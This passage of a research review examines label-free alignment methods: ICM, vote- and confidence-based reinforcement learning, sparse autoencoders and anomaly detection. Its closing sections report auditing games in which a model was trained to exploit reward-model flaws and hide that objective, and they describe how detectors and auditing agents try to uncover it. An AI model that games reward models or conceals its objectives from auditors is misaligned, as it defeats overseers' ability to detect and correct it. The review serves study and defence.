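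ICM also needs far more computation than bootstrapping. To test one new label, it recomputes the probability of every label already in the set, so labelling n examples takes at least about n²/2 runs of the model, or roughly 33,000 runs for 256 examples and 2.1 million for 2,048. With Llama 3.1 70B on four high-end GPUs, ICM took hours to label 256 examples, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues therefore used bootstrapping instead of ICM in their later tests.

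### How the answer key leaked into TruthfulQA

The consistency rule for TruthfulQA gives the method information that only the answer key contains. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and four of the claimed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are false, since the first three are capitals and Istanbul is bigger than Saint Petersburg.

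The rule requires two answers to the same question to get the same label if their true labels match and opposite labels if they differ. ICM therefore has to mark these four claims all true or all false. A model that knows only that London is a capital can then correctly reject Saint Petersburg without knowing anything about its size.

Counting the possible sets of labels shows how much the rule gives away:

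| Rule applied to the four claims | Sets of labels still possible |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| At most one city can be the biggest | 5 |
| Claims with the same true label must match | 2 |
| Both rules | 1 |

The second row is ordinary logic and doesn't require the answer key. Adding the grouping leaves only the correct labels, so someone who had never heard of these cities could get all four right. ICM doesn't apply the ordinary rule here, but the model may do so in effect. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that four contradictory claims all marked "True" look implausible, which would make that labelling less predictable and favour the correct one.

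Wen and colleagues describe the TruthfulQA rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", which would not require the answer key. Shrivastava and colleagues say that the experiments actually used the grouping by true labels, and that they used it too to keep the comparison fair. They warn that the leak may have raised both ICM's TruthfulQA results and their own results with enforced consistency.

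The rule probably doesn't explain most of ICM's 91% on TruthfulQA, because Wen and colleagues found only moderately worse results when they removed it. But the GitHub user mychiffonn got only 56% to 60% accuracy over four runs in *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, which left out the step that repairs contradictions. These runs used a different model and only 100 examples, so they are weak evidence about how much supervision the rule leaks.

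### A stray space in the prompt

The stray space at the end of the published ICM prompts may have made the original baselines look worse than they should. After "The capital of France is", Llama continues with "Paris". With a space after "is", it continues with something like "1300KM from Spain". Llama's vocabulary usually stores a word together with the space before it, so in its training text a separate space mostly comes before a number. Removing the space improved results slightly for the unaided model and more for the prompts with random labels.

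ICM's published figures may be too low for the same reason. Shrivastava and colleagues could not rerun ICM with corrected prompts, so they compared new results for the simple methods with ICM's published ones. Small differences are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

The correction matters most for the task of identifying a blogger's gender, which Wen and colleagues presented as an example of superhuman ability. They reported accuracy of about 65% for the unaided base model and 80% with true labels. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% and 78%, and think the prompt format may partly explain the difference. Their results shrink the gap an elicitation method could close from 15 points to 3. The model still does much better than the human annotators, but most of that lead existed before any elicitation. Random labels made the model worse on this task, and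 a single round of bootstrapping matched the accuracy with true labels.

### The failed reproduction

Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official ICM code on Alpaca and the gender task, and confirmed with its developers that they were using the same settings as the published results. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46%, no better than guessing, before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it reached about 65%, then fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

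Stopping the Alpaca run at its peak accuracy would have given a result 29 points higher. Choosing one of at most 256 stopping points takes no more than 8 bits of information, but those bits have to come from ground-truth labels, because nothing else shows when accuracy is highest. Without an answer key, someone running ICM would see only the growing set of labels it has assigned. ICM's own score is not an obvious substitute, since the search used that score to accept the later, worse labels.

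Other groups have had more success, so the failure may be specific to some datasets or implementations. Mahbub and colleagues, one of whom helped develop ICM, ran the search from several random starting points and kept the labels with the highest score, which requires no answer key. They tested six models on four datasets, using the same settings throughout. In 8 of the 24 combinations, examples labelled by ICM worked better than examples with true labels. The smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM-labelled examples than with no examples on three of the four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues also caution that a very different task might need new settings, which would be hard to choose well without any labels.

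### Larger training sets

ICM's benchmark results came from training sets of 2,000 to 2,600 examples. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with about 30,000. At that size, training on true labels improved accuracy by about 10 points. The simple methods either gained less, in most cases nothing, or collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. The researchers say this is because a large labelled set teaches the model something new, which its own judgments cannot do.

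The collapse probably comes from feedback. In these experiments the model labels 512 examples, trains on them, and then labels the next 512, so a mistake in one round can influence all later ones. A pass over 2,048 examples takes 4 rounds, while a pass over 30,000 takes about 59, so mistakes can accumulate over many more rounds. Labelling everything once and then training on those fixed labels prevented the collapse, which is consistent with this explanation, but the extra data still brought no improvement.

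Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself at this scale. Wen and colleagues expected it to benefit from more unlabelled data, and going from 512 to 5,000 pairs improved their reward models by 6 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 points for Claude 4 Sonnet. This is evidence that an unsupervised method can use more data up to a point, but 5,000 pairs is well below the size at which true labels began to perform better in Shrivastava and colleagues' study.

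### ICM on moral judgments

Alizadeh and colleagues, who did not help develop ICM, also fine-tuned models on the labels it gave to moral questions. On Norm Bank, three of the four base models fine-tuned on ICM's labels did slightly better than their chat versions fine-tuned on human labels. On ETHICS, a second benchmark covering several moral frameworks, ICM raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from about 58% to 80% on questions of duty and justice.

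The baseline study is a reason to be careful about what caused these gains. Alizadeh and colleagues compared ICM with unaided base models and chat models, but not with a base model shown random labels or its own earlier predictions. The unaided Llama 3.1 8B scored barely above chance on Norm Bank, as base models often do when they fail to follow the format. The experiments show that the models had learned common moral judgments, but a few arbitrary examples might have brought out many of them.

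People had also made the questions easier to answer coherently. Norm Bank draws on about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, which were rewritten with templates and supplemented with logically paired statements. ETHICS tested its annotators and kept only scenarios on which enough of them agreed, for example four out of five. This filtering is sensible because a benchmark needs an answer key, but it removes the disputes in which people would most want to know whose morality a model had learned.

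The wording of the claims also affected the results. In the test of whether models affirm human rights for different groups, all the models made fewer errors on statements that a group "should have" a right than on statements that the group has it. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned people's aspirations against bias. Some of the difference may come from literal reading, since "poor people have the right to own property" could be marked false if it is read as a description of a country where they don't.

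When nobody specifies which moral question to answer, the labels may follow a distinction other than right versus wrong. A commenter on the forum post by Wen and colleagues ran a replication of ICM on everyday dilemmas and periodically asked the model to explain its labels. By about the middle of the run, the model was separating choices that showed restraint, self-care or keeping to principles from those that showed assertiveness, duty or taking risks for a moral end. A person could defend either side, so the labels were coherent but did not identify the right choice.

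## Reinforcement learning from a model's own votes and confidence

Reinforcement learning usually improves a model's mathematics by checking its final answers against an answer key and making solutions with correct answers more likely. Two newer methods replace the answer key with a reward computed from the model's own outputs. One rewards answers that agree with most of the model's other attempts, and the other rewards answers the model writes with confidence. Neither uses written principles like those that guide the judge in Constitutional AI.

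### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the questions of a test without their answers. The model attempts each question many times, 64 in the main experiments. A program extracts the final answer aᵢ from each attempt, finds the most common answer m, and assigns the reward

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = m, and 0 otherwise

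The main experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares attempts at the same question. It converts each reward into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the question is how many positive divisors 72 has. The right answer is 12. The table shows three invented sets of eight attempts.

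| Eight answers | Most common | Its advantage | Advantage of the rest | Rewards that match the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 10, 10, 8, 6 | 12 (right) | +1 | −1 | 8 of 8 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 12, 12, 8, 6 | 10 (wrong) | +1 | −1 | 2 of 8 |
| 10, 10, 6, 8, 9, 14, 16, 18 | 10 (wrong) | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6 of 8 |

Training makes 12 more likely with the first set, but with the second it makes 10 more likely and the two correct solutions less likely. The advantages are the same in both cases, so the error can't be detected from them.

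In the last row, the vote picks a wrong answer, but the other wrong answers still correctly get a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". When they ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the vote was right on only 37% of the problems at first, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. They use this to explain why training works on hard problems. The explanation seems incomplete, because the only answer that training encourages in the last row is wrong.

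He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where repeated training leads. If p is the probability that the model gives the most common answer, an update that fully optimises the reward changes it to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. Each update multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.73, 0.88 and then 0.95. Real training goes only part of the way at each step, but He and colleagues prove that p still approaches 1 if the most common answer never changes. The model in the second row would end up always answering 10, although it was right a quarter of the time when it started.

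### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward what they call self-certainty. At each step of its answer, a model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

self-certainty = −(1 / (n·|V|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(|V|·pᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at step i. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses entropy minimization, which rewards low average uncertainty:

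r = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

With a vocabulary of only two tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a self-certainty of 0.51 and an entropy reward of −0.33. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a self-certainty of 0.02 and an entropy reward of −0.67. Both rewards are higher for the first pair, whichever token is right. In the second row of the table above, if the four solutions that end in 10 had a self-certainty of 16 and the others 14, the advantages would again be +1 and −1.

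### The reported gains

The table gives accuracy in percent. GPQA tests science, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Reward | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 29.1 | 27.7 |
| TTRL | Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
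| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Most common answer | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 54.4 | 63.6 |
| True answers | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 54.4 | 63.6 |

The last three rows come from Zhao and colleagues, who trained on a separate set of 7,500 problems. Voting did exactly as well as the answer key there, and self-certainty achieved about three-quarters of the gain. Self-certainty also raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on the true answers to the same problems lowered it slightly, to 8.5%. On CRUXEval-O, another programming test, self-certainty raised the score from 23.6% to 41.6%, and the true answers raised it to 34.1%.

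TTRL can also make a model more accurate than its own initial majority vote. On AMC, another set of competition problems, a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model's single answers were over 20 points more accurate than the untrained model's majority answers. Training on one problem evidently changes the model's answers to others, rather than only teaching it to repeat its initial majority answer to each.

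### What people supplied

People wrote the training questions and knew each had one answer that a program could check. This helps voting because wrong answers to a numerical question can differ from each other, while right answers match. Wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are all the same, so if the vote is wrong, every reward is wrong and no Lucky Hit is possible.

Voting also requires someone to specify the answer format and write a program that extracts the answer. He et al. point out that many general tasks have no suitable rule for deciding when two answers agree. Confidence rewards don't need an extraction program during training, but they still need a prompt that sets the task.

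The choice of model family is another input. Researchers have mostly used Qwen models, whose earlier training included a lot of mathematics. The entropy paper says its very large gains on Qwen2.5-Math came partly because the starting models had trouble following instructions and so scored at or near zero.

Finally, people choose the training settings and when to stop. Zuo and colleagues used 10 passes through MATH-500, 30 through AMC and 80 through AIME 2024. For Qwen2.5-Math, they also used a higher sampling temperature, which makes answers more varied. They describe failed runs with other settings in which the model's uncertainty stayed high. Uncertainty can be measured without labels, so a team could find workable settings without an answer key. Choosing when to stop without labels is harder, because in long runs the reward can keep rising after accuracy has begun to fall.

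### Random and wrong rewards

A reward can also raise test scores when it carries no information about which answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, keeping everything else the same. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward goes to | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Answers that match the answer key | 29.1 |
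| Answers that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that match a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers picked by a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the box that the prompt asks for | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced about 74% of the gain from rewarding true answers. Using the model's own votes instead raised the gain by less than 6 points. If voting had been compared only with the untrained model, all 27.1 points would have seemed to come from the votes. Rewarding wrong answers does give the model some information, since the researchers used the answer key to find those answers, and the researchers suggest that many of them are close to the right one.

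These rewards helped other models much less. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with true answers, and Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse with the random, wrong and format rewards. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models and often found no gain outside the Qwen family. This is hard to reconcile with the 15-point gain that Zuo and colleagues report for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. The two teams measured different starting scores for that model on MATH-500, 36.8% and 48.6%, so the prompts or other settings may explain some of the disagreement.

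### Habits, clipping and memorised answers

Shao and colleagues first looked for a habit that training might be strengthening. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It got 61% of the answers with code right, and 28% of those without. Every reward, including the random one, raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more, though the share later fell when the reward was based on true answers.

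To test whether the code was causing the improvement, they made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised its accuracy by 15 points but lowered Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct's by more than 21 points. When they rewarded only answers that used the right format and contained no Python, the format reward stopped helping. The reward for wrong answers still helped without Python, so code is only part of the explanation.

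A random reward should push equally in both directions, so Shao and colleagues also had to explain why it strengthened any habit. In their revised abstract, they attribute this to clipping, a feature of GRPO that stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, such as 20%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues give an example in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the upper limit at 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits its increase. Random updates therefore tend to favour what the model already does. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, although some runs improved by chance.

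Wu and colleagues think the main cause is benchmark contamination, meaning the test problems and their solutions were in the model's training text. They gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's completion rate was zero.

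Contamination is a very direct form of hidden supervision, because the model has already learned from people's answer key. If it has memorised the answer to a problem, its attempts will tend to agree on that answer, and rewarding agreement will make it give that answer more often, even though the training loss contains no labels.

To avoid contamination, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. True rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random and wrong-majority rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, and rewarding errors made it collapse. This fits the contamination account, but newness is not the only difference between these long decimal calculations and MATH-500. AIME 2025, written after the models' training data ended, is a closer comparison. There, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for true answers, while the other rewards changed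 accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internal workings of Qwen models and also proposes that training with spurious rewards activates memorised answers.

Wu and colleagues also found that putting questions into the official chat template greatly lowered the untrained Qwen model's baseline score. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the score it reached without the template.

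Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both main explanations. They calculate that the clipping bias is too small to be a useful learning signal, and they report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models too, which contamination of Qwen can't explain. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards do not reliably help and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and describes it as unresolved, because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

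*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) later found that the prompt had a large effect. The experiment started with a partly trained version of OLMo-2 and trained it further on strings of random tokens, with random rewards. When the instruction "Solve the math problem" came before the tokens, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens alone gave a very different result. The questions and rewards contained no mathematics, so only the instruction indicated which of the model's abilities to use.

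Memorisation doesn't account for every label-free gain. Llama 3.1-8B could complete the text of hardly any MATH-500 problems, yet its instruction-tuned version improved with TTRL in the original experiments. But a gain on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a reward works unless the researchers also report results for a random reward with the same model and prompt.

### Collapse in long training

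He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems with the majority reward. At first it matched or beat a model trained on true answers. Later its attempts agreed with each other more and more while its accuracy fell. They tuned five label-free rewards and found that nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they repeatedly trained models on their own labels.

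The way training failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the product of token probabilities favours short answers, so the model's answers became too brief. Repetitive text has low average entropy, so rewarding low entropy led the model to repeat itself. Models trained with voting or self-certainty rewards declined more slowly. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries to make the gains last by comparing certainty across several attempts instead of maximising its average.

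Training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. He et al. also chose 32 problems on which the model's vote was nearly always wrong. Training never corrected those votes, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. This helps explain how TTRL can work when most of its votes are wrong, since practice on one problem can strengthen habits that are useful on another. Better test scores therefore do not show that the rewards were right.

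*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to this kind of influence between problems. In its experiments, collapse was more likely when there were more training problems or when the starting model was less certain. Removing a direction of change that the problems shared prevented collapse, and adding that direction back made collapse happen again. Models that started out confident never collapsed, even when trained for much longer.

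He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training on true answers. Across seven models, later collapse was associated with larger gains, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They say the test needs no true labels, but they define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%, and reward accuracy compares the model's rewards with those from an answer key. A team without the key would need another sign of collapse and would have to show that it predicts gains equally well.

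### Questions without an answer key

These experiments mostly tested models on mathematics, programming and science, so they bear on alignment only indirectly. They show that a model can improve without a label for each question, at least when it already tends to give the right answers. In alignment, whether a reply is honest or a plan is safe is often a yes-or-no question that nobody can check, and a model's mistakes on it may all be in the same direction.

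*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides voting errors into two kinds. The first comes from taking too few samples, and the second from the model favouring a wrong answer however many samples are taken. More sampling removes the first kind but makes the second nearly certain. If a model wrongly calls a plan safe in 60% of its attempts, the majority of 9 attempts will be wrong about 73% of the time, and the majority of 65 attempts about 95%. Wang and colleagues say that the second kind generally cannot be identified without outside supervision, so their method deals only with the first. It matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

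How often a model gives an answer is still useful evidence of whether it is correct on familiar problems. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem and found that very common answers were usually right, rare ones were usually wrong, and those in between were unreliable. But the researchers needed the answer key to establish this, and the pattern may not hold for moral or safety questions. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that even in mathematics a majority can reflect a systematic error.

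One remedy is to add a check from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a popular wrong answer gaining votes from round to round until a tool's result corrects it. He and colleagues also recommend outside checks, such as running a program or a proof checker. They also had models check their own solutions to number puzzles, which worked much better than rewarding low entropy. Only one of the two checking prompts worked with the Qwen3-1.7B base model, but both worked with the version that developers had trained to follow instructions.

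Most judgments about honesty or harm cannot be checked automatically, as a formal proof can. Label-free warning signs, such as disagreement between attempts or high entropy, would also be absent when a model is confidently wrong. Its training might well stay stable, since the confident models did not collapse.

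## Searching for failures nobody has named: sparse autoencoders and anomaly detection

The methods covered so far all start from a target that somebody chose, such as truth, harmlessness or the right answer to a maths problem. Sparse autoencoders and anomaly detectors can be trained without one. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, and an anomaly detector flags whatever looks unlike a set of trusted examples. Nobody has to describe a failure beforehand, so these methods are the best candidates for finding unknown ones.

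### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each number in a model's activations usually responds to many unrelated things, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that turns an activation vector x into a list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. The list is often much longer than the original vector. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give one common loss:

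L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x̂ is the rebuilt vector, so the first term measures the error. The second term adds up the sizes of the features, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. Some versions drop this penalty and keep only the K largest features.

Suppose x is (2, 2) and the SAE has features for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild x by setting the first two features to 2 each, or by setting only the third to 2.83. The error is about zero either way, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.40 for the pair and 0.28 for the single feature. Training therefore favours a separate feature for any combination that occurs often. Many such combinations match a concept, such as the Byzantine Empire or words that rhyme with "it".

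### What people supply

This loss uses no labels, but people choose the texts, and the texts affect which features the SAE learns. In examples that Peng and colleagues collect, an SAE trained on news headlines has features for cats and the film industry, while one trained on speeches in the US Congress has features for postal reform and the national debt. An SAE is unlikely to learn a separate feature for a kind of misconduct that never appears in its training texts.

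The features also have no names at first. Researchers usually name a feature by showing a language model some texts on which it is high and some on which it is low, and asking what the high ones share. They can test the name by having a model mark new texts for the concept and comparing the marks with the feature's values. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found names that were wrong or too broad. One feature picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic name was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, named for mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after translation into French.

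Somebody then has to decide which features matter. One SAE in that study has about 131,000 features, so picking a single one takes 17 bits of information. Kantamneni and colleagues get this information from labels, averaging each feature separately over the positive and negative training examples and keeping the features whose averages differ most. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead picks features by how much information they carry about the class label. Both methods use labels, so a probe built with either one is supervised, even though the SAE that supplies its inputs was trained without supervision.

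### Known and unknown concepts

If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, probes built on them should need fewer labels or cope better with bad ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary kinds of probe, then repeated the selection with SAE probes added to the choices. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average AUROC when data was plentiful and balanced, and brought no meaningful improvement when labels were scarce or one class was rare. When some labels were wrong, an SAE probe compared directly with an ordinary one did no better.

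The study also shows how a weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets when the SAE probes could use every word of a text and the ordinary probes could use only the last one. When the ordinary probes could also use every word, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern known concepts, where the researcher starts with a concept and wants to detect it. A rebuilt vector can't contain more information than the original, so an SAE has little to add for that task. They think SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts, where the researcher wants a list of candidates, such as possible reasons people click on a headline. An unreliable feature also does less harm here, because the researcher can check the suggested concept directly on the texts.

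This argument seems right, but "unknown" means something narrower here than in "unknown failure". To find out what drives clicks, researchers need the number of clicks for each headline, and they keep the features that predict it. Peng and colleagues also cite work that used SAEs to study human preference data and found that people often favoured toxic responses. Nobody had planted that problem, so it's a real discovery, but the recorded preferences showed which features to look at. Someone searching a model for an unknown failure may have no outcome, like clicks or preferences, to predict.

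SAEs are also not the only way to make discoveries. An SAE feature for ungrammatical text led Kantamneni and colleagues to suspect errors in a well-known grammar dataset, and a vote among three language models differed from 25% of its labels. They later found that an ordinary probe trained on labels pointed to the same errors. They say SAEs have one theoretical advantage, because an SAE can separate several relevant patterns while an ordinary probe finds only the most relevant one.

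### Measuring distance from trusted examples

An anomaly detector learns what trusted examples have in common and scores a new example by how far it departs from them. A standard score is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The vector μ is the average of the trusted examples, and the matrix Σ describes how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. D is large when x differs from the average in a way that trusted examples rarely do.

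Suppose two probes read the same text at different layers. On trusted texts, each probe's readings average 0 with a variance of 1, and the two probes usually agree, with a correlation of 0.8. For readings a and b, the formula becomes D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36.

| Readings | Ordinary distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 3.16 |
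| (3, 3) | 4.24 | 3.16 |

The readings (1, −1) are each unremarkable, but the probes rarely disagree like this, so the text scores three times as high as one with readings of (1, 1). A text with readings of (3, 3) gets the same score as the (1, −1) text, although its probes agree and it may just be an unusually clear case. The distance measures only how unusual a text is, so a person still has to find out whether anything is wrong with it.

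### Quirky models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on models trained to make mistakes on cue. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, as in 21 + 34 = 65.

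The researchers trained a probe at every layer and combined the probes' outputs into one vector per question. They fitted the distribution to Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset, then measured how well distance from it separated Bob's hardest quarter of questions from Alice's. The table gives averages over 11 datasets.

| Probe that supplies the measurements | Trained on labels? | AUROC |
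|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.94 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.93 |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | Yes | 0.92 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | No | 0.91 |
| CCS | No | 0.90 |

The detectors were nearly perfect on most of the arithmetic. They did worst, with AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.90, on three datasets where the models behaved much the same for Alice and Bob. The names differed in those datasets too, so the detectors were evidently responding to more than the word "Bob". They may have picked up disagreement between layers, as in the example above. Mallen and colleagues found that probes at middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth in Bob's questions, while probes at later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output.

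They write that their detectors work "without access to any labeled examples". The detectors worked without examples of Bob's errors, but five of the seven kinds of probe had learned from true-or-false labels. CCS and PCA use labels only to set their sign, which doesn't affect this distance because reversing a probe changes μ and Σ to match. The detectors also combine all layers, so there is no need to choose one. The CCS and PCA detectors therefore needed no right answer for any single question, and their AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.05 lower.

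The method still targeted truth, because the researchers measured anomalies in the outputs of truth probes. A detector fitted to raw activations would be less tied to truth, but it might also flag any unusual subject or writing style.

### A trusted set is a labelled set

Mallen and colleagues could trust Alice's easy questions because people can check the answers. Calling a set "trusted" labels every example in it "normal". This may save the work of labeling thousands of examples one by one, but the label has to be true of all of them. If one answer in 1,000 contains a problem that nobody noticed, a set of 4,000 will contain about four such answers, and the chance that it contains none is about 2%.

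A few bad examples in the trusted data may hardly move the average, but a common fault becomes part of the detector's baseline for normal behaviour. If a model flatters every user, the trusted conversations will contain flattery and the detector won't flag it. People can remove only the faults they recognise, so anomaly detection can find an unknown failure only if that failure is mostly absent from the trusted data.

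The same study also shows how much the choice of data can contribute. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's answers and one trained on true answers. When they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's, it recovered 15%. The share recovered by PCA fell from 54% to 36%. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". In principle, a label-free method can learn from data that nobody has checked, but both of these methods did better on checked data.

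Using the detector also requires choosing a threshold, which AUROC does not account for. If both groups' distances followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch only half of Bob's answers at a threshold that flags 1% of Alice's. Setting that threshold requires trusted hard examples, which may not exist. Mallen and colleagues warn that a detector fitted to easy questions may treat truthful answers to hard ones as anomalies.

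### Choosing a detector without known anomalies

An anomaly detector's accuracy depends heavily on its settings. In *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks*, Ding, Zhao and Akoglu (2024) studied detectors based on autoencoders, which flag the examples they reconstruct badly. Choosing the settings with the lowest training loss requires no labels, but it can favor an autoencoder that reconstructs everything well, anomalies included, and therefore detects nothing. Ding and colleagues report that other label-free scores, such as agreement among several detectors, are often no better than choosing at random.

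Their own solution uses labels from earlier tasks. They take past datasets in which people have marked the anomalies, train a model to predict how well each setting will work, and apply it to a new dataset that has no labels. On 35 benchmark datasets, this method detected anomalies significantly better than most of the eight alternatives. It might well work for one of their examples, using past medical records to help with a new disease. But for AI failures, it would favour detectors that are good at finding the kinds of failure people have already found.

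### Blind tests with planted flaws

Researchers test such tools by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit about 50 flaws in reward models, for example by recommending films for no reason or writing numbers with needless decimals, and to hide this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective.

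Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later version of the game for AI agents. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The most important tools read the model's internals and searched its training data. Searching the training data helps a lot in this game because Anthropic planted the flaw partly by training the model on documents that describe it. An unplanned failure would rarely come with such documents. Anthropic also developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, and says this may make the results unrepresentative.

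An SAE did pick up this objective in a public copy of the model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained the model to conceal the objective and found that simple prompting methods no longer revealed it. They ranked SAE features by their activity on the prompts from that model's training and examined the top 20. One feature was active where the model recommended films, used needless decimals or exploited other reward-model flaws. It also responded to chemistry and technology, so someone who didn't know the objective could easily have overlooked it. The researchers are unsure that it would have helped a blind team.

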